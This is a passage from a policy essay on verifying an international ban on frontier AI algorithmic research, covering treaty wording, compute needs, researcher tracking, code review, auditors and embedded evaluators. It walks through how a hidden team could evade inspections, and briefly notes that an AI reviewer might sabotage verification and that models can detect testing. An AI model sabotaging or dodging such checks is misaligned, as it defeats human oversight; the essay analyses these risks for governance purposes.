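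The last paper contains no experiments. If its new learning rule belongs to a paradigm beyond machine learning, the book's treaty restricts it automatically. If the rule counts as machine learning, the treaty restricts only improvements to methods used for frontier models, and nobody builds frontier models this way. The November draft restricts the paper only if the proof materially advances toward superintelligence, and a proof about an untested method can't establish that. Most such papers lead to nothing useful, but a rare one could weaken a compute limit more than the other four papers combined.

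### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Neither version of Article VIII exempts safety research. The November draft allows special permission for large training runs that serve safety evaluations, but that exception is in the article on training. The book's treaty invites governments to fund research on interpretability and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), so its drafters evidently expect this work to continue. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions could be that the alignment field has a years-long record of solving its problems.

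Some alignment methods also make AI more useful. Researchers who wanted AI to follow human wishes did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The method then became a standard step in building assistants such as ChatGPT. It would be hard to write a rule that permits safety research but forbids capability research, because the next such method would be both.

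*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, from alignment research, which has to show what a system cannot be made to do, even under deliberate pressure. This distinction works reasonably well for safety tests but less well for training methods, which can make a model both safer and more capable. Even safety tests can contribute to capabilities research, because testers who want to show that a model lacks an ability have to try hard to bring it out, and may learn how to get more from the model.

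Authors could be asked to do some of the sorting. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical alignment papers briefly assess whether the method would help malicious users. A similar statement about capability gains would give the Research Controls division a starting point, though researchers assessing their own work would have an obvious interest in the answer.

The overlap is probably small enough for a research ban to be compatible with safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, by testing for dangerous abilities, forecasting progress, and auditing models for unwanted objectives. Little of this requires a better way to train models. The paper also argues that slower development gives safety researchers more time with systems at each level of capability. The overlapping work could continue as controlled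 research, but neither draft guarantees this.

### The objection to defining a ban by its outcome

Both drafts define superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernandez argues that if the law identifies a forbidden system this way, by the catastrophe it could cause, nobody can prove a violation until it is too late. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at about human level across all cognitive tasks.) She wants lawmakers to ban specific precursors instead and to hold developers liable whatever their intentions.

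Her model is nuclear arms control, where inspectors use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as rough estimates of what a bomb would take. These figures are not treaty caps. For AI, she offers illustrative thresholds based on abilities such as replicating autonomously or systematically deceiving people. She expects that without precise lines, companies would treat the ban as they treat tax law, with lawyers finding legal ways to do most of what it was meant to prevent.

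Hernandez was partly answering *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024). Tsvibt doubts that a fuzzy definition is fatal to a ban, since the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. Courts, for example, distinguish murder from manslaughter without a numerical threshold. Hernandez replies that society can survive a court's mistake about manslaughter. She adds that prison deters people from testing the limits of criminal law, whereas she expects an AI ban to rely on fines. Her second argument looks weaker now, since the Sanders–Casar and Sobel bills both provide for long prison terms.

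Her objection applies to Article VIII of MIRI's November draft, which restricts research that advances toward a system nobody has built or knows how to build. It does not apply to most of the draft, which limits training by counting operations. The draft presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorization and beyond those limits is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove it.

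The book's version avoids much of this problem because a laboratory can measure whether a method makes training more efficient without deciding whether it leads to superintelligence. But it would also ban a large part of ordinary AI research, including work that would never have contributed to anything dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for legal rules whose wording doesn't match their purpose. The book's wording has this problem because it covers too much, and the November wording may have it too if the people interpreting it read it too narrowly.

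In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that benign AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. His 2026 paper on verification treats the question of which research to restrict as out of scope. The research page of MIRI's governance team lists no later paper devoted to that question.

### What an inspector could report

Inspectors need a clear definition of a breach before they can report one. Suppose an inspector finds the 15% optimizer in a Chinese laboratory. Under the book's treaty, a before-and-after measurement would show that the work was restricted, leaving only the question of whether it was controlled or prohibited. Under the November draft, the Chinese government could reply that 15% is not dramatic, and the inspector would have no number to cite. The Executive Council would have to settle the dispute by consensus,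 so China could apparently block a finding against itself.

The United States would then have to decide how to respond to something that might not be a violation. The November draft allows sabotage or seizure of chips as a last resort in response to activities aimed at superintelligence, including breaches of Article VIII. A government could use the vague wording as an excuse either to act or to avoid a confrontation. Whistleblowers would have a similar problem. An employee who sees a colleague improve an optimizer may not know whether it is illegal, though they would know to report a secret data center.

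The difficulty of automated monitoring also depends on how restricted research is defined. Scher notes that if an agreement prohibited all new training, software that monitors chips would only have to distinguish training from inference. Most realistic definitions are harder to enforce this way, because permitted and prohibited experiments can look alike. Better training data can also make models more capable, but "better" is difficult to define, so Scher suggests rules about things inspectors could look for, such as how much of the data is AI-generated or which subjects it covers.

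The November draft has one clearer rule, which the book's treaty lacks. The technical body would keep a whitelist of approved AI techniques, and training runs above 10²² operations could use only those techniques. Inspectors could refuse permission for a run because its optimizer was not on the list, without having to decide whether that optimizer advances toward superintelligence. But the whitelist would not cover smaller runs, where people could discover new techniques, so the legality of that research would still depend on Article VIII.

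## What traces does algorithmic research leave?

Someone looking for a better training method needs ideas and chips to test them on. Outsiders can observe some of this, because chips cost money and draw power, and researchers have employers, colleagues and publication records. Whether anyone would notice a secret project depends on how many chips and people it needs.

### How many chips an idea takes

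The best evidence on chip use comes from a MIRI study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of two leading downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, had adopted in those models or their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and noted how fast the hardware was.

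Some algorithmic research takes very little computation. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on a single machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. An H100 running at half its rated speed could repeat them all in under a day.

Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2 (roughly 10²¹). He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, so this conclusion is to be expected, but he published his data and others can check his count.

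The count by operations is reliable. Eighteen of the 36 techniques took less than 10²¹ operations. Nine of these took almost none, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. One technique, for splitting a model across many chips, was tested on the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

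The count by hardware is less certain, because Barnett's table has a hardware figure for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Fourteen of those fit within eight H100s, and two more fit within the sixteen that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities. But ten of the thirteen innovations without a figure took more than 10²² operations, which would take eight H100s at least a month, so their developers probably had more than eight. If all thirteen needed more than eight, the share that fits within eight drops from 61% to 39%.

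Most of the innovations in the half that fits are also old. Barnett estimates that the number of operations used to develop a new innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost none, and that the amount of hardware used has grown about 2.1-fold a year. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would need between three months and a year and a half to repeat the experiments behind any one of those seven. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations.

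This matters because large clusters are much easier to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite hard to find. Scher calls a cluster of eight effectively undetectable, since he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. So if Barnett's trend continues, the typical project, which is now practically undetectable, would grow to a size that might be detected.

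Algorithmic research might use less compute under a ban. Barnett expects that researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. His totals may therefore exceed the compute that the discoveries required.

The computation figures in published papers leave out a lot, including failed experiments and later tests by other teams. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much this adds. Even if the transformer's inventors had used ten times as much computation as their paper shows, one H100 could do all of it in nine days.

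### Ideas that fail at scale

A hidden team with only a few chips would have trouble telling which of its ideas were good. Scher writes that many ideas work in small experiments but scale poorly, citing a 2025 interview with Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer. Small tests would also have understated the largest known gains, which grew with scale. Scher infers that anyone trying to advance the frontier would have to run larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

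How much larger depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a company that can predict the result of a full-size run from experiments a thousandth as large, and so can test a thousand ideas with the compute for one full run. For a model at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, each experiment would take 10²¹ operations, or about a day and a half on sixteen H100s at half speed. A full-size test of one idea would take about four years on the same chips.

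The need to test at scale protects a ban only to the extent that extrapolating from small models to large ones is unreliable. It seems fairly unreliable at present, judging by what Dean and Shazeer report, but researchers can work on improving it using small models.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Researchers short of chips could also think harder about which experiments to run. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu apply it to research compute, K, and cognitive labor, L. With equal weights on the two (an arbitrary choice, to keep the example simple), their formula is

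research effort = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is above 1, extra labor can make up for missing chips. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute, and as σ approaches zero, research effort approaches the smaller of K and L.

Suppose a secret project has as much labor as a leading company but a hundredth of the compute. Its research effort would be about 35% of the company's if σ is 2.58, but only 1% if σ is near zero. Inspectors who controlled chips would have a nearly hopeless job in the first case and a fairly easy one in the second.

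Whitfill and Wu estimated both values from the same data, which covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by raising compute per employee more than proportionally, compute and researchers are substitutes. The first version of the model gave that result, with σ at 2.58. The second version counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models instead of raw compute. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and σ came out at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

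The data can't show which version is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and its headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. The most serious problem is that the companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

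Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research, citing Whitfill and Wu as well as a 2025 post by Tom Davidson, which Whitfill and Wu cite for its summary of the wider debate. More than a year later, this is still true. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, list experimental compute as a possible bottleneck but don't say how severe it is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the question out of its model.

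Even the more reassuring estimate poses a problem for a ban, because in that version the bottleneck depends on research compute divided by the compute of the model the company wants to build. A secret project that plans a final training run a hundred times smaller can run as many relevant experiments on a hundredth of the chips. The bottleneck would slow people trying to build an enormous model, but not necessarily people looking for a way to build a capable small one.

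### How many people there are to watch

Scher and colleagues argue that there are so few top AI researchers that governments could perhaps track a significant fraction of them. Their headcounts vary enormously with who counts as relevant:

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief, and one executive's remark |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists, scaled up |
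| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No source given |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI platforms and courses |

David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. His estimate helps indicate whom a company would put in charge, but a person can discover a better optimizer without being trusted with that kind of budget.

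Scher and colleagues based the figure of 5,000 on the contributors named for six models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. They counted 2,708, including 1,135 from Google, then nearly doubled the total to allow for Anthropic, xAI and others that don't publish such lists. The lists date from 2024 and 2025, so the number has probably grown.

The largest figure is based on counts such as the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the 4.8 million people who have taken a popular machine learning course. Most of these people could not improve a frontier model. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of relevant people.

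Barnett's table lists seven of the 36 innovations as coming from universities, so a government that watched only company staff would have missed about a fifth of them. Five of those seven took less computing capacity than three H100s. Barnett notes that developers tend to cite work from their own organizations, so the real share from universities may be higher. The 36 innovations came from seven countries, including Canada, Germany and Singapore.

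Two large states could keep track of tens of thousands of people, since the American government alone tracks far more people with security clearances. But the list would cover people skilled in the current methods. Scher and colleagues concede that work on a different approach to AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware, and there is no particular reason to expect those few to have attended the conferences.

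### What criminal penalties would do

Most people on the list would probably stop if the work became illegal. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to about 1–10% of its previous level, because people would fear punishment, the work would carry a stigma, and investors would withdraw. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether enforcement is credible.

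A large fall seems likely to me, mainly because a company that developed a better model in secret could not openly sell it, so it would have no way to pay for thousands of engineers and the chips they use. But no survey or comparable case supports the particular range, and it matters a lot which end is right.

Researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work, so cutting research effort by 90% may cut progress by less than 90%. *Efficiency vs Capability* models this by making the rate of progress proportional to effort raised to a power, λ. The table below shows how long a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take at reduced effort. At full effort, with efficiency tripling every year, it would take 4.2 years.

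| Remaining effort | No duplication (λ = 1) | Heavy duplication (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 years | 13 years |
| 1% | 420 years | 42 years |

The values of λ are only illustrations, and the calculation assumes that improvements stay equally hard to find. Still, it suggests that criminal penalties could give alignment researchers decades more time, even if nobody ever caught a secret project. In the least favorable case, the researchers would gain about nine years, which would be useful but might not be enough.

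Criminal law deters employees and investors, but not a government that has decided to run a secret project and can promise its researchers immunity. If 10% of 5,000 people continued the research, 500 would remain, and if 1% did, 50 would. If Luan is roughly right about how few people are critical, a single state could staff a serious project from that remainder. A rival government could therefore be nearly as worried as before even if total effort fell by 95%.

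### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that people do the research. AI systems now do part of it, and the threat of prison can deter only the people who run those systems.

It is hard to say how large a part AI plays in AI research, even at a single company. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's article about the report, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), says that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

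A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of the same company's Gemini models, gave a rather different account. He called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that AI agents at the lab control part of its computing budget and choose and run experiments for the next Gemini. The company has not disclosed how much of the budget they control. Kavukcuoglu said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

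The two accounts are compatible, because AI can do a lot of the work without making the whole process much faster if people or chips still limit the speed of the rest. The October report also describes an earlier period, and an executive talking about his own products has reason to be enthusiastic. Going by METR's estimate for Anthropic, other companies may be further along.

The 88% gives inspectors limited reassurance because it measures the share of changes that a human touched rather than how much of the work humans did. If one engineer can steer ten times as many changes as before, a secret project that would have needed 500 people needs only 50, even though a human still touches nearly every change.

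Fewer people means fewer potential whistleblowers. Suppose that each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 members, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. With 20 members it is about 18%. (The 1% is invented, and a government would presumably choose the 20 for their loyalty.)

A project can also expand without hiring anyone. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers equals the computing capacity available to run them, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and divided by the computing capacity needed to run one copy. If the project doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and recruiters, landlords and conference organizers would see no change.

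Chips would then be the main thing left to look for. According to Scher, most projects need both human experts and compute until AI is good enough at research, after which they need only compute. They would also need a copy of a capable enough model. This shift makes the unresolved value of σ more important. A thousand AI researchers on a small cluster would mostly wait for results if experiments are the bottleneck, but they could make real progress if thinking can replace experiments. Scher also warns that smaller models may be able to do research on consumer hardware.

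Automation makes research easier to inspect in some respects. AI agents work largely in text and code, which software can screen, whereas a human researcher can have an idea and leave no record of it. Google DeepMind also keeps its agents' reasoning visible to humans, according to Faisal, so inspectors there could read it. Reading everything a human researcher writes is a serious invasion of privacy, but Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to intensive monitoring of AI systems.

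The objections still apply, because most AI systems work for somebody, and a record of what an agent did usually includes what its user asked for. Monitoring also works only on chips that inspectors know about. Even on those chips, Scher and colleagues consider it much harder to check that an existing model is not doing forbidden research than to check that nobody is training a new one. They wrote in 2025 that the problem was less urgent because existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much by themselves. They also warned that this monitoring will become harder, and might become impossible, the longer AI develops before an agreement.

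## How could known laboratories be checked?

Inspectors would start with the laboratories and chips they already know about. Scher expects an agreement to require organizations to declare themselves if their legal work resembles restricted research, or if they have the people and money to do such research. OpenAI and DeepSeek would have to declare themselves. He assumes companies like these generally obey the law, so inspectors would mostly deal with honest mistakes, disputed cases and the occasional rogue team. Of the 28 mechanisms in his catalogue, twelve apply to declared organizations and five to chips inspectors already monitor.

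*Article IX* of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty divides the work between a domestic agency in each country and an international Research Controls division. The domestic agency would keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to the boundary of the ban, explain the rules to them and punish violations. The Research Controls division would do the checking that other countries rely on. It could interview researchers, keep track of where former AI researchers live and work, and place auditors in selected organizations. It would remove as much sensitive detail as possible from its reports to the Executive Council.

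### Registering research plans

As the earliest check, a declared laboratory would submit its plans for controlled research before starting work, and reviewers or their software would decide whether each plan is legal. Ethics boards already review plans for studies on people, and the US Food and Drug Administration does the same for clinical trials. Scher thinks automation could make this process much faster than either.

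Registration mainly prevents accidental violations, because a team with an honest plan learns early if any of it is restricted. It also takes away an excuse, since if inspectors later find restricted work, either the reviewers misjudged the plan or the laboratory bypassed them. Scher considers bypassing the reviewers a flagrant violation in itself.

But reviewers see only what somebody writes down, and research rarely follows its plan. A study of translation errors can turn into a study of optimizers within weeks. If AI agents design and run their own experiments, only another AI could review each one without delaying the work. A government could start a registration scheme today if it first decided which research to restrict.

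Some honest teams will still discover a forbidden method by accident. Article IX requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such discoveries, and to share the reports with the Research Controls division. This gives researchers a legal way to handle a discovery. But the division, an international office, would gradually collect descriptions of the best forbidden methods, which spies would want.

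### Code review that reports only violations

Nearly all machine learning research involves writing code, and Scher puts automated code review first among the tools for checking declared organizations. An AI would read all the code that a laboratory writes for research and products, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. If the AI found a new training algorithm, it would alert the inspectors without showing them the code. A human would look at the code only after an alert.

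False alarms matter a lot because somebody probably has to look at the company's code to resolve each one. If a company makes 20,000 code changes a week and the reviewer wrongly flags one in a thousand, inspectors have 20 false alarms to resolve every week. At one in a hundred they would have 200, and the promise of confidentiality would mean little.

The reviewer does not have to catch every forbidden change, though. If a secret project needs fifty changes and the reviewer has a 10% chance of catching each one, the chance that it misses all fifty is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the changes as independent. In practice, a disguise that fools the reviewer once will probably fool it again.)

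A rival government would need to know that the laboratory had submitted all of its code and that the agreed reviewer had read it. It would also have to trust the reviewer. Scher worries that an AI reviewer might be tricked, might not be good enough at the job, or might try to sabotage the verification.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data center, inspected and approved by both sides, that could run computations on secret material without revealing it. A laboratory could send in its code, and only the verdict would come out. The two governments would still need some way to know that the laboratory had submitted all its code.

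Companies already use AI tools to find bugs and security holes, and developers could adapt some of these to look for violations. Confidential testing between organizations has begun on a small scale. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes evaluations in which Google could not see the outside evaluator's test prompts, and a biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute. These tests were easier than checking a lab for violations would be, because a set of test questions is tiny compared with a company's entire code and Google had agreed to take part. Domestic regulators could probably start using automated code review soon, but it could not yet satisfy a rival state.

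### Resident auditors

Full-time auditors could notice things that don't appear in the code, such as a team that has stopped discussing its work at meetings or a senior researcher with no visible project. Article IX would place them in organizations that used to do AI research and in projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research.

There is good precedent for keeping inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher and colleagues note that each commercial plant has two. American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site.

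The number of auditors seems manageable. One for every hundred technical staff would mean about fifty auditors for the roughly 5,000 people at the top AI companies, or a hundred if the United States and China each insisted on sending their own. Finding qualified people would be harder. An auditor has to recognize a new training method when its inventors describe it as something else, and most people who can do this have built frontier models themselves. They may have friends at the company, or be tempted to use what they learn there.

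Researchers can also think about an optimizer at home, unlike a nuclear reactor's operators, who need the reactor itself. Auditors would therefore have a better chance of noticing an organized project than one person's idea. Scher suggests adding monitoring software on work devices and secured workrooms without personal phones, but these would considerably reduce researchers' privacy.

### Review before publication

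Under pre-publication review, declared laboratories would show their results to the verification authorities before releasing them. Software could do the initial sorting. Computer scientists often work semi-publicly, for example in public code repositories, so the review would have to cover code and informal posts as well as papers.

By the time reviewers see a paper, the laboratory has already made the discovery. Refusing publication only keeps other people from learning it. This can still be valuable, because a secret project with a few chips could otherwise use everything the rest of the world publishes. A laboratory that breaks the rules deliberately would not submit its results, so review would mostly catch laboratories that misunderstood the rules.

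Reviewing research before publication could also make other checks harder. Published research is one of the cheapest sources of information about a country's AI work for outside observers, and a strict review would remove the most informative part of it. Governments could set up the review quickly where their laws allow it, since it requires no new technology.

### Inspecting permitted training runs

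Scher also considers reviewing the methods used in legal training runs especially valuable. Operators of monitored clusters would submit their training runs, including all the code, to inspectors, who would look for unfamiliar methods. The rule could apply to every run or only to runs above a threshold such as MIRI's 10²² operations.

Inspecting large clusters would make secret research less useful. A group with a small hidden cluster might discover a better method, but it would probably want a large cluster to take full advantage of it. If inspectors watch all the large clusters and reject unfamiliar methods, the group can use its discovery only on its own chips. With MIRI's whitelist, inspectors would only have to compare the code with the list.

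Inspectors can treat an unfamiliar method as a violation only if they know what the company was already using when the ban began. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so a company could claim that a new optimizer was an old one it had never published, and inspectors would have no way to tell.

Scher's suggestions for record-keeping include a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code, which could help inspectors tell old methods from new ones. On the first day of the ban, the company would deposit a digital fingerprint of its code, a short number that changes if anybody alters the files. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the methods. If inspectors later questioned the optimizer, the company could show them the old file for them to check against the fingerprint. Any method without a matching fingerprint would count as new.

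The inspectors also need to know that the code they read is the code that ran. The November draft would let them rerun part of a declared workload and declare a mismatch if the results differed. If the operator used a secret method throughout, rerunning any part should expose it. If the operator used it for only a tenth of the run, there is an 88% chance that twenty randomly chosen segments would include at least one affected segment. Inspectors could also use tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

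Some facilities would have permission only to run existing models. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow network cables could keep a large cluster from being used for training. But they would not prevent small experiments that fit on a few chips.

Inspectors could read training code today, but they could not prove to a rival state that the code was complete. Harack and colleagues, a large group that includes Scher, judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate already assumes that algorithms may improve rapidly and that governments will use AI for secret work. But it covers rules about computation in general, and a rule against "novel methods" would also require someone to judge which methods are novel.

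Inspectors would have to review the training data separately. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data a model learned from, but Scher does not consider them ready for use.

### Cheaper and narrower checks

Scher's catalogue includes several tools that would add some assurance without being enough by themselves:

| Tool | What inspectors would get | Main weakness | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
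| Signed attestations | Regular statements from five or more employees in different divisions that no restricted research is active or planned | Little use against a skilled violator | Yes |
| Record-keeping | Meeting notes, code changes and computing logs on request | Weaker evidence than resident auditors provide | Yes |
| Inference monitoring | Alarms from software that screens prompts, tool use and answers | Users or models may disguise the work | In part: companies screen their own traffic but can't easily prove that they screen all of it |
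| Approved-model lists | Assurance that chips run only models considered unable to do restricted research | Nobody can reliably show that a model lacks an ability | Not yet |

Attestations could be modelled on the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which makes American chief executives personally certify financial reports, with criminal penalties for lying. Attestations might work best on employees who don't want to lie, because a refusal to sign would give inspectors a reason to ask questions.

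Inference monitoring and lists of approved models address AI that does the research itself. A list of approved models would be safer than a list of forbidden ones, since an unfamiliar model might be a capable researcher. But this would require a trustworthy way to prove which model a chip is running. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher notes has a poor record.

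Inspectors could also test finished models for unexplained improvements. If a laboratory's models kept getting better under a ban on better methods and larger training runs, the improvement would need an explanation. But researchers are not good at predicting a model's abilities from the resources used to build it, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Such tests could therefore justify an investigation but not prove a breach.

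### One project from plan to training run

Suppose that a former frontier laboratory registers a plan to train a model that translates medical records. The run will take 3 × 10²² operations, so under MIRI's thresholds it needs approval and monitoring. The plan lists the network design, the data and an optimizer from the whitelist, and the reviewers approve it. Three members of the team then decide to develop an optimizer that needs only half as much compute. (The laboratory and all its numbers are invented.)

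If a team starts optimizer research after registering a different project, the registered plan won't reveal it, because the laboratory was honest when it submitted the plan. Registration helps later, since nobody on the team can claim they thought the project included optimizer research.

The three researchers test their idea in forty small experiments of 10²⁰ operations each. If they use the company's systems, this is the first point at which the breach could easily be discovered. The code reviewer would find an optimizer that is not on the whitelist, and the computing logs would show training jobs unrelated to the plan. A resident auditor might also hear about the work from a colleague. But sixteen H100s could run all forty experiments in less than six days. If the researchers used chips that inspectors did not know about, none of these checks would detect the experiments.

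Next, the team wants to use the optimizer in the registered run. If it submits the new code, the training review compares the code with the whitelist and finds the breach. If it submits the old code but runs the new code, the inspectors can rerun 1% of the training, which takes sixteen H100s about ten hours. The inspectors would have to allow for small rounding differences, which would appear even if the team had submitted the code it ran. A different optimizer should usually produce much larger differences.

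Suppose the inspectors miss this too. The finished model is about as good as one trained with 6 × 10²² operations using the approved optimizer, but the improvement may be too small to stand out in tests. The next attestation helps only if at least one signer knows about the project. The team can publish a paper on medical translation without mentioning the optimizer, and reviewers would find nothing wrong.

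The team is therefore most likely to be caught when it uses company systems, either for its experiments or for the final run. If the researchers avoid those systems, they still have their optimizer, but they can't use it on a large monitored cluster without risking discovery.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

No laboratory has yet accepted inspections like these. The closest arrangements began in the second half of 2026, when two American companies let outside evaluators work inside them. These evaluators study risks from AI models and how well the companies manage those risks, and nobody has asked them to enforce a research ban.

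In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and works in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Dmytro Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian site InternetUA reports that the team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in certain categories, including customer data and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly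 whether it considers a redaction justified.

Evaluators who arrive only when a model is finished miss much of what happens during development, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. Inspectors looking for research would miss even more if they waited for a finished model, because a forbidden experiment may never lead to one.

The most relevant trial produced METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

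Even with this access, the evaluators could not measure the pace precisely. Different ways of analyzing Anthropic's scores on a version of Epoch's capability index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Inspectors under a ban would have an easier task, because they would only need to know whether progress had stopped, but with uncertainty this large they could still miss small gains.

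Anthropic also had broader redaction rights over this report than the October announcement described. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about the evidence that was removed.

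OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access in September. In November the company announced a more limited program with four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), to study whether models try to subvert the people controlling them.
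- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. An unredacted copy goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

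The most awkward rule for research inspectors is the one on conversations with employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as explaining that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee described a forbidden project, OpenAI could refuse to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose the refusal, but not what the employee had said.

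Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes that it does not fulfill Altman's promise. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Inspection by a rival state

A company that invites an evaluator can choose one it trusts and end the arrangement if it goes badly. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR's willingness to disclose how much Anthropic redacted is some evidence of its independence, but the objection about revocation is harder to answer. A treaty inspector would need a right of access that the laboratory could not withdraw, and a rival government would want inspectors it had chosen itself.

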